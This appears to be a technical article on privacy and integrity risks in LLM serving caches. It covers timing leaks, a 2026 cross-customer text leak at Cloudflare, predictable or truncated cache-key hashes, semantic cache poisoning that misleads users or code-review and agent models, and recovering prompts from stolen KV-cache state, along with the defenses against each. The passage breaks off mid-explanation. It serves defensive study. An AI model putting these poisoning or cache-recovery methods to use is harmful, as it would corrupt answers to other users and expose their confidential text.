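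On eight instances, prediction mode still added 0.28 seconds to the median response time for hits, but it did not change the median for misses. Simpler rules that treat all requests alike add much longer delays. The table compares the average delays that Sun and Xiao found necessary to hide a hit from the sender of the request. They used recorded traffic from two instances for every rule except Isonomy's.

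| Rule | Average added delay per request |
|---|---|
| Wait at least 4.5 seconds before every answer | 2.26 s |
| Release answers only at multiples of 5 seconds | 2.78 s |
| Delay all answers to a slow response time for the current load | 0.98 s |
| Apply Mirage's delay to every text, including first guesses | 1.60 s |
| Isonomy in prediction mode | 0.17 s |

The security result is less precise than the throughput result. Sun and Xiao report an advantage of at most 0.07 with Isonomy, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. Both figures come from tests with 16,384-token texts, which had only a few hundred trials each, and the data are consistent with a true advantage of up to 0.175 with Isonomy. Tests with 7,168-token texts had thousands of trials and put the upper limit at 0.045, but the advantage in those tests was only about 0.2 even without protection. On a mixture-of-experts model,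 whose speed depends on the content of the text, execution mode leaked with an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87 until Sun and Xiao adapted it.

All of these figures describe an attacker who times the guess itself. To judge the indirect channel, where the attacker times other requests, Sun and Xiao tested whether customers of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini APIs can notice work done for somebody else. They sent a request with either a very long or a short prompt, and timed other small requests they sent around it. The long prompt clearly slowed its own answer, with an advantage of 0.79 to 0.997, but had no detectable effect on the other requests. The highest upper limit on that effect in the main tests was 0.037. If a hit affects other requests no more than a long prompt does, the advantage from timing one of them is at most 2 × 0.037 = 0.074.

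This is encouraging evidence about three large services, but it covers only one small model from each and the routes that Sun and Xiao tried. OpenAI sends requests that begin with the same cached text to machines that hold it, so an attacker would be most likely to share a machine with the victim when their requests begin with the same text. The evidence is weakest for this case, because the test had only 196 trials and could not rule out an advantage of up to 0.138 in detecting the long prompt.

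The theorem still applies to Isonomy. Isonomy gives a request that hits the cache no faster answer and no discount, so the hit gives that request no benefit a customer could detect. But the extra throughput shortens queues for customers, which is also a signal. On a service with thousands of customers, each text may have too small an effect to detect while all the texts together still make everyone's answers faster. The formula allows this because the limit grows with k. The zero-leakage standard in *Where the Savings Go* also has to hold in the worst case, including on an idle server, whereas Isonomy is meant only for services where customers can't notice each other's load.

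A company with a few GPUs probably doesn't meet that condition, since the indirect attack worked on one to four instances. Before relying on Isonomy, an operator has to run the load test on its own system, including at quiet hours and with requests that reach the same instance. If the small requests slow down when the long prompt arrives, separate salts are safer.

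## Keeping leftover memory out of other customers' answers

A salt controls which cache entries a request can find, but it doesn't help if the server then reads the wrong part of its own memory, as happened at Cloudflare in 2026. From August 27 to September 9, customers who sent extremely long prompts to GLM-5.3, an open model on Cloudflare's Workers AI service, could receive answers containing text from other customers' requests. Cloudflare disclosed the leak on October 26. According to KIberblick, Cloudflare counted 155 affected answers, all to prompts of more than 681,280 tokens (the length of several novels).

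Unlike in a timing attack, people received other customers' text without guessing anything, but they couldn't choose whose text they got because it came from whatever requests the same model had processed shortly before.

### How the text leaked

Cloudflare explains that prefill and decode for GLM-5.3 run on separate GPUs because computing speed usually limits prefill, while memory limits decode. After prefill processes a prompt, the network hardware uses remote direct memory access (RDMA) to copy the KV cache directly into a decode machine's memory.

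The leak had two causes, a wrong setting and a bug in SGLang. Cloudflare set the context window, the longest text the model accepts, to 1,048,576 tokens. The prefill GPUs had room for the KV cache of only 681,280 tokens, so prompts in the top 35% of the advertised range didn't fit. Cloudflare knew about the gap before launch but assumed SGLang would reject those prompts with an error.

SGLang marked these requests as rejected and replaced each prompt with a one-token placeholder. But a later step checked only whether a request had finished, not whether SGLang had rejected it, as Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) explains. The rejected requests therefore continued to the decode machines.

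Suppose the prompt had 700,000 tokens and each block (SGLang calls them pages) held 16. The decode machine would reserve 43,750 blocks. Prefill would fill only one, but decode would read them all, including the 43,749 that still held state from earlier requests. The model would continue from that state as if the prompt had included the text that produced it.

The fault damaged integrity as well as confidentiality, because the customer got a fluent answer based on a prompt they hadn't written. *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d’IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes the leaked text as fragments of other users' requests, which arrived without an error message.

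The figure of 155 counts answers, not the customers whose text leaked, and one answer could draw on leftover memory from several requests. Customers who sent only short prompts didn't receive anyone else's text, but their own could still appear in someone else's answer.

Cloudflare found no evidence of deliberate exploitation, and the affected requests looked like normal long-context use. An attacker would have needed only an ordinary account and a prompt above the limit. Separate caches for each account would not have prevented the leak, because decode read the old blocks without a lookup.

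### Why servers leave old text in memory

Servers skip clearing old blocks to save time, which is safe only if new state fully overwrites a block before anything reads it. When separate machines handle the writing and reading, each keeps its own records, and the old contents can leak if those records disagree. On a single server, one scheduler tracks both, and KIberblick reports that such installations did not have this fault.

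Clearing a block takes little time in itself. At its memory speed of 1.5 trillion bytes per second, an A100 GPU could clear the 128 MiB of state from the earlier 1,024-token example in

134,217,728 / (1.5 × 10¹²) seconds ≈ 0.09 ms,

compared with roughly 50 ms to compute it. But clearing uses memory bandwidth, which decode machines are already short of. It also has to finish before the new state arrives, or it will erase part of it.

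If Cloudflare's decode machines had cleared memory blocks when reserving them, other customers' text would probably not have leaked. The answers would still have been wrong, because the model would have continued from empty memory. Clearing is a useful second safeguard for sensitive workloads, but it doesn't fix the underlying fault. Disks need the same care. In September, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that its Containers service could expose data that earlier workloads had left on disk.

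### Why the tests missed it

Before launch, Cloudflare tested whether requests returned the right status codes and whether answers streamed at a good speed, but it didn't check what the answers said. A leaking request would have passed because it returned status code 200, which means success, and streamed normally.

An unusually fast first token on a very long prompt with no cache hit would have been a warning sign. Cloudflare measured prefill at about 10,160 tokens per second for the previous version, GLM 5.2. At that rate, a 700,000-token prompt takes about 69 seconds to process, while a one-token placeholder takes almost no time.

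A simple content test would also have exposed the problem. The tester puts an invented fact in a very long prompt and asks the model to state that fact. The model can't answer correctly if the prompt never reached it.

An SGLang user had also reported the bug on the project's public issue tracker on July 6, seven weeks before the launch, but described it as garbage output rather than a data leak. That mistake is easy to make, because the remains of many short requests may look like nonsense when a model continues from all of them at once. Developers who receive such a report need to find out where the nonsense came from before they treat it as a quality problem.

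Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic found the leak and reported it through Cloudflare's bug bounty program late on September 8. The next day, Cloudflare declared an incident, reproduced the leak within 25 minutes and withdrew the model from public use at 14:00 UTC. It reopened the model at 19:40 with a corrected configuration and a patched engine.

Cloudflare's status notice that day mentioned only "increased errors", not that customers' text might have leaked, and IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026) lists the incident as minor. The full account appeared almost seven weeks later, together with one from the SGLang team. Delaying the account until a fixed release was available probably protected other operators who had the same bug, but it doesn't explain why affected customers should have had to wait too. Digital Matters points out that Cloudflare's report does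 not mention contacting them. A buyer can ask for a contract that requires direct notice of any exposure, however few answers it affects.

### When a cancelled request keeps writing

While fixing the bug, the SGLang team described a wider class of faults that it calls "distributed use-after-free". In programming, a use-after-free is an error in which a program goes on using memory that it has already released. Here two machines are involved, and one of them releases memory while the other is still writing to it:

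1. A decode machine reserves blocks for request A and tells a prefill machine where to send the state.
2. Request A ends early, for instance because the customer closes the page, and the decode machine releases the blocks.
3. The decode machine gives the same blocks to request B, which belongs to another customer.
4. The last of A's state arrives and overwrites part of B's.

The model then answers B partly from A's text. RDMA makes this hard to prevent at the last moment, because the network hardware writes directly into memory without software on the receiving machine first checking whether the blocks still belong to A. The error can happen without an attacker, since customers often cancel requests.

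KIberblick reports that the problem affects SGLang installations that run prefill and decode on separate servers and use the software packages Mooncake, NIXL or MORI to transfer the state between them. The default settings had been vulnerable since the 0.4 series in early 2025.

Other engines can also mix up their memory. *vLLM Base Scheduler KV Cache Corruption Vulnerability Analysis* lists a flaw in vLLM's scheduler that corrupts the KV cache, with a severity of 5.6 out of 10. Such corruption doesn't necessarily reveal anyone's text. No other operator appears to have published a first-hand account of model state crossing between customers, but the lack of accounts is only mildly reassuring, because Cloudflare's leak produced no errors and ended only after an outsider reported it.

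### Checks between the prefill and decode machines

The check with the least overhead compares token counts. Prefill reports how many tokens it has processed, and decode starts only if that number matches the length of the prompt. At Cloudflare, prefill would have reported one token for a prompt of more than 681,280. But this check can't detect a late write from a cancelled request, because the write doesn't change the new request's token count.

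The decode machine can prevent late writes by keeping a cancelled request's memory blocks reserved until the prefill machine confirms that it has stopped sending. No other request can use that memory in the meantime. At 128 KiB per token, a single cancelled request of 100,000 tokens would tie up 12.2 GiB.

Prefill machines can also hold memory for too long. vLLM's *Eagerly abort cancelled final-step requests* describes what happened when customers cancelled requests during the last step of prefill. vLLM treated those requests as complete and kept their blocks until a timeout expired, although no decode machine would ever fetch them. Some timeout is necessary because the decode machine may have crashed. On a decode machine, however, releasing blocks after a timeout is safe only if late writes can no longer arrive, for example because the server has closed the connection.

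SGLang also offers a transfer checksum, a short number calculated from the cached state. The decode machine uses it to check whether the state it received matches what the prefill machine sent. The option is off by default because it adds work, and it doesn't yet support every model architecture. To calculate a checksum, a machine has to read all of the state once more, which takes at least 0.09 ms on an A100 for the 1,024-token example. The calculation itself takes additional time, so operators have to measure the actual overhead on their own hardware.

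A checksum would have caught Cloudflare's fault only if it covered every block that decode was about to read, not just the one prefill had sent. It also can't replace delayed release, because it misses a write that arrives after the comparison. It is meant to detect accidental changes, since someone who deliberately alters a block may be able to alter the checksum too.

Cloudflare had described a different safeguard about three weeks before it launched GLM-5.3. Each block in GPU memory gets a tag that changes whenever the server assigns the block to a new request. Before the decode stage reads a block, the server compares the tag with the one it recorded for that request and aborts the request if they differ. In tests with 8,192-token prompts, the check reduced throughput by 0.38% to 0.79% and increased 95th-percentile response time by 0.42% to 0.80%. Cloudflare turns the check on separately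 for each deployment.

The tags protect against reading a block that belongs to another request. In the GLM-5.3 leak, the blocks belonged to the right request but held old contents, so the tags would probably have matched. A late write also leaves the tag unchanged. The check adds less than 1% overhead, so it is still worth using, but an operator can't rely on it alone.

### Which SGLang versions have the fixes

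The SGLang team released its fixes in stages and did not add them to older version series. Cloudflare recommends version 0.5.22 or later, but that minimum is now out of date because OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) describes a separate critical flaw in versions 0.5.10 through 0.5.22 that lets a remote attacker run code on the server.

| SGLang version | Protection against leftover state and late writes | Critical code-execution flaw |
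|---|---|---|
| 0.5.19 and 0.5.20 | Temporary settings, which don't replace an upgrade | Yes |
| 0.5.21 | On by default for Mooncake and NIXL | Yes |
| 0.5.22 (October 19, 2026) | Also covers MORI | Yes |
| 0.5.23 | Some further fixes | Outside the listed range |
| 1.0.0 (December 4, 2026) | Builds on the 0.5 series | Outside the listed range |

An attacker who can run code on a server doesn't need a caching fault to read customers' text, whether they gained that ability through this flaw or through unsafe handling of data from other machines. On November 8, an intruder used a code-execution vulnerability in SGLang to enter a server at the hosting company NEAR AI. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have observed the requests that the server was processing that day, including those in its confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details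 of about 100 users.

Earlier versions of SGLang sometimes adjusted or ignored a setting they couldn't honor and continued with a warning. In the cases that version 1.0.0 covers, the server now refuses to start or rejects the request with an error, as LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026) explains. The developers treat any remaining silent override as a bug. This is the right direction after an incident that began with an unenforced limit, but it doesn't guarantee that SGLang will catch every mismatch. Upgrading also takes some preparation, because version 1.0.0 removes the old gateway, and its replacement doesn't yet support rate limiting or TLS termination, the step that decrypts customers' connections. Operators who used the gateway for these have to provide them another way.

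### What an operator should check, in order

1. **Find the affected deployments.** List every model that runs prefill and decode on separate machines, with its engine version and transfer software. Upgrade SGLang beyond 0.5.22, and confirm in the release notes that the new version includes the fixes for the transfer software in use.

2. **Compare the cache pool with the context window.** SGLang prints the size of the pool in its startup log. If the pool holds fewer tokens than the context window, lower the context window. Cloudflare now gives GLM-5.3 a prefill pool of about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the window. Repeat the comparison after any change to the weights, their precision or the way the model is split across GPUs, because each of these affects how much memory is left for the cache. Cloudflare has made this comparison part of its checks before deployment.

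3. **Reject long prompts early.** Count the tokens before the request reaches prefill, and return an error if there are too many. Cloudflare's patched engine rejects such prompts before any data moves between machines. A separate limit in front of the engine still works if a later version of the engine brings the bug back.

4. **Test the content of answers near the limit.** Use prompts just below and just above the configured maximum, with a different invented fact in each. The model should return the right fact for every accepted prompt and an error for every rejected one. If all the tests use the same text, a leak can go unnoticed, because the leftover state may contain the correct answer.

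5. **Test cancellations on a busy server.** Run this test on an isolated copy of the service with synthetic text, so that a failure can't expose customers. Give each test account its own recognizable text, cancel some requests while prefill is sending state, and search the other accounts' answers for text that isn't theirs. Late writes depend on timing, so a few clean runs prove little.

6. **Turn on the checks that the deployment supports.** In SGLang, the transfer checksum is the option `--disaggregation-enable-kv-checksum`. If it costs too much to use everywhere, an operator can still use it in tests and for the first days after an upgrade, when new faults are most likely to appear.

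7. **Prepare to find and report a leak.** Send complaints about garbled answers or unfamiliar text to the security team as well as to the people responsible for quality. Watch for long prompts that finish prefill implausibly fast. Keep records of prompt lengths, errors and cancellations, which don't require storing the prompts themselves, so that it is possible to work out later which answers a fault affected.

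A buyer can't run most of these checks, but can run the content test with harmless text at the longest context the provider advertises. A wrong answer doesn't prove a leak, since models also make mistakes with long prompts. An answer about something the buyer never sent is a reason to stop using the model for confidential work and to report the answer to the provider immediately.

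## Making sure a lookup returns the right cache entry

If two texts have the same cache key, a server can give the model the wrong state even if it stores and moves every block intact. The model then answers a prompt that the customer didn't write, and the server reports no error.

### Accidental and deliberate collisions

A key of b bits can take 2ᵇ values. Among n blocks there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair has a chance of 1 in 2ᵇ of sharing a key. As long as the result is small, the chance of at least one collision is therefore about n² / 2ᵇ⁺¹. For a billion blocks, this gives

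64-bit keys: (10⁹)² / 2⁶⁵ ≈ 0.027, or about 3%
256-bit keys: (10⁹)² / 2²⁵⁷ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶⁰.

A billion blocks at 2 MiB each, as in the small Llama example, take up about 2 petabytes. A GPU with 40 GiB set aside for the cache holds only about 20,000 such blocks, and the chance that any two of them share a 64-bit key is about one in 90 billion.

These odds are a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, who can search for a collision deliberately. Anyone who knows the hash function can compute keys on their own computer and contact the server only after finding a match. Most hash functions are built to be fast and to spread ordinary data evenly, and their structure often allows shortcuts in such a search. Cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256 are designed to prevent shortcuts, and nobody has published one that makes it practical to find collisions in SHA-256. Without a shortcut, finding any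 two texts with the same 256-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts per second.

Keys need a strong hash function as well as enough length. xxHash, the faster option that vLLM warns about, produces 128-bit keys, so the chance of an accidental collision among a billion blocks is about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹. But it isn't designed to withstand a deliberate search for collisions.

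### The predictable hash in vLLM

Until 2025, vLLM computed its cache keys with Python's built-in hash function. Each key depends on the one before it, so for the first block vLLM used Python's empty value, None, in place of a previous key. *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains that up to Python 3.11, the hash of None depended on its location in memory, which normally changed each time the server started. All the keys changed with it, so nobody outside could compute them in advance. Python 3.12 made the hash of None a fixed number, and from then on the same text had the same key on every vLLM server.

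The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-25183 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). According to the entry, *CVE-2025-25183 Detail* (February 7, 2025), someone who knew which prompts were in use could deliberately fill the cache with state from a colliding prompt. Version 0.7.2 fixed the flaw, and older versions had no known workaround.

OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) rates the severity at 2.6 out of 10. The rating assumes that the attack is difficult, requires an account and some action by a victim, and causes limited harm to integrity and none to confidentiality. Assuming no harm to confidentiality is reasonable for a deliberate attack, because an attacker who can work out the key of somebody's text usually knows the text already. But the rating seems too low for a public chatbot with a known system prompt, where one wrong entry can affect every conversation.

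An accidental hash collision can reveal text that the recipient didn't know, which is why *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a thread on vLLM's forum, proposed switching to SHA-256. vLLM has offered SHA-256 since version 0.8.3 and used it by default since 0.11. Operators should check the setting on the server itself, because vLLM's documentation for version 0.12 still had instructions to switch it on.

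The stronger hash adds little delay. In the forum thread's measurements, hashing 50,000 tokens took 3.64 ms instead of 0.83 ms on an Apple M2 and 7.78 ms instead of 1.53 ms on an Intel server processor. By the earlier arithmetic for a 7-billion-parameter model, prefill for that many tokens takes at least 2.25 seconds, so the stronger hash adds less than 0.3%. The extra time is a larger share of a full cache hit, which takes about 17.5 ms by the same arithmetic.

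Machines that share a store also have to compute the same keys. vLLM's default way of preparing data for SHA-256 can give different results in different versions of Python or vLLM, so vLLM also offers a reproducible method. Mismatched keys cause unnecessary misses but can't return an entry for the wrong text.

### What the key has to cover

A strong hash only helps if its input includes everything that affects the cached state. vLLM hashed images with BLAKE3, a cryptographic function, but OSV's *PYSEC-2025-43* (2025) explains that it hashed the raw pixel data without the width and height, so two images of different shapes could have the same key. The flaw, CVE-2025-46722, affected versions from 0.7.0 until the fix in 0.9.0. OpenCVE's *vLLM has a Weakness in MultiModalHasher Image Hashing Implementation* (2025) lists its severity as 4.2, higher than that of the predictable hash. vLLM now converts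 images to a common color format and includes their dimensions in the hash.

A server can also weaken a good hash by shortening it. Wu, Ying and colleagues found that SGLang kept only 30 bits of a SHA-256 hash for some images. At that length, about 39,000 images give an even chance of an accidental collision. SGLang later added a separate image cache that kept 64 bits, which makes accidental collisions rare but is still short for a service that has to withstand a deliberate search for collisions.

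Adapters need the same care, as Song and colleagues' test of shared stores showed. Including the adapter's name in the key is enough only if the name changes whenever the adapter's weights do. The model version matters most when state can outlast the server process. Suppose an operator installs new weights and keeps the cache on disk. If the key covers only the tokens and the company's instructions are unchanged, the new model continues from state that the old one computed.

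An operator can test for such gaps by sending the same text repeatedly and changing one thing each time, such as the adapter, the image dimensions, the number format or the model version. Every change that affects the state should produce a cache miss.

### Six attacks on cache lookups

*Cache Me, Catch You*, presented in February 2026, covers ten programs. Seven are serving engines or related systems with prefix caches, and the other three, GPTCache, ModelCache and LangChain, offer semantic caches. Five of the seven used hashes that exposed them to deliberate collisions: vLLM, AIBrix, LMDeploy, rtp-llm and Hugging Face's TGI. The prefix caches of SGLang and TensorRT-LLM were not exposed. SGLang searches a tree of tokens, so its prefix lookup doesn't depend on a hash.

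Wu, Ying and colleagues describe six attacks. The first three mislead a service's users, and the last three make a model fail to catch something it was supposed to check.

| Attack | Access it needs | Result in the test | What stops or limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt collision | An account on a shared cache; the system prompt | Later answers followed the attacker's instructions | SHA-256 keys; a secret random starting value makes it impractical |
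| Semantic cache poisoning | An account on a shared cache | On average, 66% of customer questions hit a poisoned entry | A model that checks each hit reduced this to 27% |
| Poisoning with retrieved documents | An account on an application that adds documents to questions | Similar success with 100 poisoned entries instead of 500 | Checking each hit should help, but the study didn't report a separate test |
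| Full prompt collision | An account on a shared cache; the complete beginning of the target prompt | A code reviewer missed a suspicious package | SHA-256 keys or a secret random starting value |
| Block collision | A way to submit text for review; the system prompt | The reviewer overlooked one block of code | SHA-256 keys or a secret random starting value |
| Image collision | A way to submit images | A filter for dog pictures let one through | Hashing the dimensions and a common color format |

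The tests ran on the researchers' own machines with vLLM 0.6.4, Python 3.12 and GPTCache 0.1.44. Finding a collision for vLLM took about 30 minutes on two processor cores and cost about $0.05, so the "high complexity" in the official severity rating seems doubtful. The prefix and image tests used chosen examples, so they don't show how often such an attack would succeed on a busy service. A popular system prompt is hard to replace because frequent genuine requests keep it in the cache, at least until the prompt changes.

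A secret random starting value prevents attackers from searching on their own computers, because they can no longer compute the server's keys. They have to send guesses to the server instead. Wu, Ying and colleagues estimate the effort for a cache of 50,000 messages with 400 tokens each. A message fills 25 blocks, so the cache holds 1.25 million keys, and each new message adds 25 chances of a match. With 64-bit keys, the expected number of messages is

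2⁶⁴ / (25 × 1,250,000) ≈ 5.9 × 10¹¹.

They round this up to 2⁴⁰ and put the cost at about $88 million. The estimate assumes that attackers can only guess at random, which is less certain for a function not designed to resist attack, and using SHA-256 avoids relying on that assumption.

vLLM, SGLang, GPTCache, AIBrix, rtp-llm and LMDeploy confirmed the problems. By the time of publication, vLLM, AIBrix and GPTCache had fixed theirs. GPTCache's fix is an optional filter that uses a language model to check each hit, so operators have to configure it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1953* (2025) lists the AIBrix flaw as low severity and fixed in version 0.3.0. Anyone who runs LMDeploy, rtp-llm or TGI, or sends images to SGLang, should check which hash their version uses.

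### Why semantic caches match the wrong question

A better hash can't stop semantic caches from returning the wrong entry, because they are designed to match questions that are similar but not identical. GPTCache, for example, uses an embedding model to compare each question with earlier ones, and returns the stored answer for the closest match if the similarity reaches a threshold, 0.8 by default.

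*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why matching similar texts conflicts with resisting attacks. In a good cryptographic hash, changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output, so similar texts have unrelated keys. A semantic cache needs similar texts to have similar keys, which lets an attacker search for a false match by gradually moving a text's key closer to the target's. A stricter similarity threshold makes false matches harder to find but also rejects more genuine paraphrases.

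They also prove a simple limit on accuracy. Let h be the share of new questions that match a given cache entry, and v the share that the entry answers correctly. The correct hits can't outnumber the questions that the entry answers correctly, so

share of hits that are wrong ≥ 1 − v / h.

For example, if an entry matches 3% of all questions but correctly answers only 2%, at least a third of its hits are wrong.

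Wrong matches are common even without an attacker. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, replayed 63,796 real chatbot prompts through a cache with a similarity threshold of 0.90. They found that 84.2% of the hits were invalid, judged by the benchmark's grouping of equivalent prompts. The invalid share was 85.8% for search queries and 46.7% for classification tasks.

How strict a threshold of 0.90 is depends on the embedding model. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set the threshold at 0.556 for one model and 0.904 for another to accept the same 500 paraphrases. An operator who changes the embedding model therefore has to choose the threshold again, using questions from the actual service.

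### Poisoning a semantic cache

An attacker can cause a wrong match by sending a question that resembles a common one but leads the model to give a false answer. The cache stores that answer and returns it to later users who ask the common question. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who asks whether a child can take aspirin and receives a dangerous "yes".

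The attack requires only an ordinary account on a cache that users share. Wu, Wang and colleagues succeeded in 88% of cases on GPTCache, 82% on Amazon's semantic cache, 89% on Microsoft's and 87% on Alibaba's. They didn't know which embedding model or threshold the three commercial services used. Heavy traffic can push out a poisoned entry, and entries on Alibaba's service expired after only ten seconds by default, but an attacker can notice when an entry has gone and submit it again.

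Zhang, Liu and colleagues used an attack that can make a cache match a common question to an unrelated one, and achieved an 86% hit rate. In a test with AI agents, which use stored answers to decide what to do next, 90.6% of the targeted lookups returned the attacker's entry. One agent in their case study placed an unintended financial order.

Adding retrieved documents to the question can make wrong matches more likely if the cache compares the whole prompt. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, the average similarity rose from about 0.77 to 0.83 when prompts included documents, because different questions often retrieved the same documents. But the documents also corrected some of the false answers, and the share of hits with a poisoned answer fell to 92%.

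Giving each customer a separate index keeps one customer's poisoned answers from reaching another. But visitors to a public chatbot can still poison each other's answers if they share an index.

### Checking the answer before reusing it

Several defenses check a match before the server returns the stored answer. LaCache, published in August 2026, compares answers because attackers can choose their question freely but have less control over the model's answer. When a new question matches a stored one, a small model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer. The server returns the stored answer only if its first 20 tokens are similar enough to the fresh ones. Otherwise, the main model answers the question.

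Liang and colleagues compared LaCache with three other defenses. The first is a perplexity filter, which rejects questions with unusual wording. The second is a filter that also measures how well the answer fits the question. The third uses a language model to assess suspicious questions. The table shows how many poisoned entries still reached a later user, counting only attempts in which the attacker had already induced the false answer.

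| Defense | Key collision | Direct request for a false answer | Override of the original question | False background information | Genuine paraphrases accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 91% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Perplexity of the question | 65% | 87% | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| Perplexity of question and answer | 52% | 58% | 72% | 41% | 95% |
| Language model as judge | 1% | 47% | 44% | 87% | 99% |
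| LaCache | 0% | 4% | 1% | 14% | 93% |

The judge detected key collisions easily because the attacker's question was about something else, but it did much worse when the question contained the victim's own words.

LaCache's error rate rises to 14% with false background information, which can lead the model to imitate the style of the genuine answer. The rate is much higher when the false content comes after the 20 tokens that LaCache checks, with 50.7% of the poisoned entries passing, or 17% of all the attacker's attempts. Liang and colleagues note that in 29 of the 34 successful cases, the user saw the genuine answer first and the false content often contradicted it. This is less reassuring if the false content is an advertisement or a harmful link, which doesn't need to replace the genuine answer.

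LaCache also has a proof that it detects attacks with high probability. The proof assumes that the embedding model finds a clear difference in meaning between the false answer and the genuine one, and that the difference already shows in the opening. A wrong fact in an otherwise identical sentence can break the first assumption. In Liang and colleagues' examples, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" had a similarity of 0.824 to the genuine answer, and a false boiling point for water had 0.827. LaCache required a similarity of 0.70 in the main tests, so it would have accepted both.

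Another group found the same weakness on a larger scale. Zhang, Yao and colleagues set each defense to reject 5% of valid hits, and at that setting LaCache blocked every key collision but only 37% to 39% of poisoned entries in fluent language. LaCache's results in the table above are therefore too optimistic for a service that answers short factual questions.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues propose examining the stored question instead. If the model answers every plain rewording of a question correctly, a poisoned question has to contain something extra that produces the false answer. The defense removes parts of the stored question k and measures whether any shortened version s is more similar to the new question q:

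gain = maxₛ sim(s, q) − sim(k, q)

Removing the extra part of a poisoned question raises the similarity, while removing words from a genuine paraphrase usually lowers it or barely changes it. Removing harmless additions such as "please answer briefly" can also raise the similarity, so a second check tests whether the removed words influenced the stored answer. The server rejects the match only if both checks flag it.

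This defense blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of poisoned entries, depending on the type of attack. It adds about 0.02 to 0.11 ms per hit, because the server prepares the shortened versions when it stores the entry. LaCache takes 50 to 69 ms per query when a small model writes the fresh opening, depending on the setup, and 109 ms when the main model writes it. An attacker who knew the victim's question and optimized against the new defense still succeeded in 8.7% of attempts, compared with 58.7% without it. With a weaker embedding model, the block rate for the hardest type of attack fell from 82.0% to 70.5%. The method can't detect mistakes the model makes without manipulation, and it works only if the stored question includes everything the attacker wrote.

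The two defenses use different evidence and could work together, but neither study tested them together. Even the better error rates are high for medical advice, payments or an agent's actions. An operator can avoid this attack by letting only staff add entries to the shared cache, with answers they have checked, and sending every other question to the model. Users then can't choose what other users will read, though a lookup can still return the wrong entry.

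## Protecting state that is stored or sent between machines

Salts and strong cache keys don't stop someone from copying cached state directly from a disk, a network link or a machine's memory, because copying needs no cache lookup. Copying becomes easier as operators extend the cache beyond the GPU. Chen and colleagues explain that Cloudflare also keeps cached state on solid-state drives so that sessions stay available longer.

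A stolen drive can hold a lot of text. At 128 KiB per token, the figure for the small Llama model, one terabyte holds the state of

10¹² / 131,072 ≈ 7.6 million tokens,

or about 30 million characters of prompts and answers. The files contain only long lists of numbers, but Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, showed that someone who has the model can turn them back into text, often word for word. Cached state therefore needs the same access rules, encryption and deletion dates as the prompts themselves.

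### Three ways to recover the text

The attacker in this study can read the KV cache and has the weights of the published model the service is based on. They might get the cache from the network between prefill and decode machines, from storage, or from data left in GPU memory.

The first method, inversion, calculates backward from the keys or values. If the matrix of weights that produced them has an inverse, the attacker can undo the multiplication. This gives the vector that represents the token in the first layer, but only intermediate results in deeper layers, which are much harder to turn into text. Most newer models store fewer keys and values per token, which usually leaves too little information for the calculation.

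In the second method, called a collision attack (unrelated to hash collisions), the attacker runs candidate tokens through their own copy of the model and compares the resulting state with the stolen state, one token at a time. The state of any single layer is enough. If the attacker can also obtain the state of texts they already know, they can use it to calibrate the comparison.

In the third method, injection, the attacker loads the stolen state of all layers into a copy of the model and prompts it to repeat the preceding text. This is much faster than the collision attack because it takes a single run.

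Luo and colleagues tested all three on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The table shows BERTScore, which measures how close the recovered text was in meaning to the original. A perfect match scores 1, and random text scores below 0.1. Ranges cover the first, middle and last layers.

| Model | Inversion, first layer | Collision | Calibrated collision | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
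| LLaMA-7B | 1.00 | 0.45–0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.79–0.89 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.06 | 0.67–0.82 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.65–0.87 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.23 | 0.55–0.92 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, attacker has only the base model | 0.08 | 0.49–0.64 | 0.26–0.89 | 0.61 |

The calibrated collision attack recovered almost all of the text when the attacker had the exact model. It needs the cached state from only one of the 32 layers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which is 4 KiB per token, so encrypting only some layers would not protect the text. Even without calibration, the attack took an average of five seconds per prompt on the smallest model. The timing attacks on shared caches, by contrast, often need hundreds or thousands of requests to the victim's server.

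The last row represents a service that has trained a published model further and kept the new weights private. That helps, but unpredictably. In a separate analysis of one passage, using the last layer, the calibrated attack identified 97.8% of tokens correctly on this model. If errors are independent, the chance of recovering 100 tokens without a mistake is

0.978¹⁰⁰ ≈ 11%.

But a contract with two wrong words in every hundred is still perfectly readable.

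State from a model with secret weights is harder for an outsider to read, because all three methods require the model or a closely related one. Secrecy offers little protection against the operator's own staff, or against an intruder who can reach both the weights and the cache. A later leak of the weights would also expose any copies of the state that still exist.

### How KV-Cloak disguises the state

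Luo and colleagues propose a defense, KV-Cloak, that scrambles each block before it leaves the GPU. Let K be a matrix that holds one attention head's keys for a block, with one row for each of the 16 tokens. The server stores

K′ = S P (KM + A).

M and S are secret matrices that the server can reverse. M mixes the numbers within each row, and S mixes the rows with each other. P shuffles the rows into a new random order for every block, and A is a secret mask. The same steps apply to the values.

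If S and M were the only protection, an attacker who can obtain the state of texts they choose could work out both. The shuffle hides which row belongs to which token, and 16 rows have 16! ≈ 2.1 × 10¹³ possible orders. Shuffling identical rows would change nothing, so the mask makes the rows differ even when a block repeats the same token.

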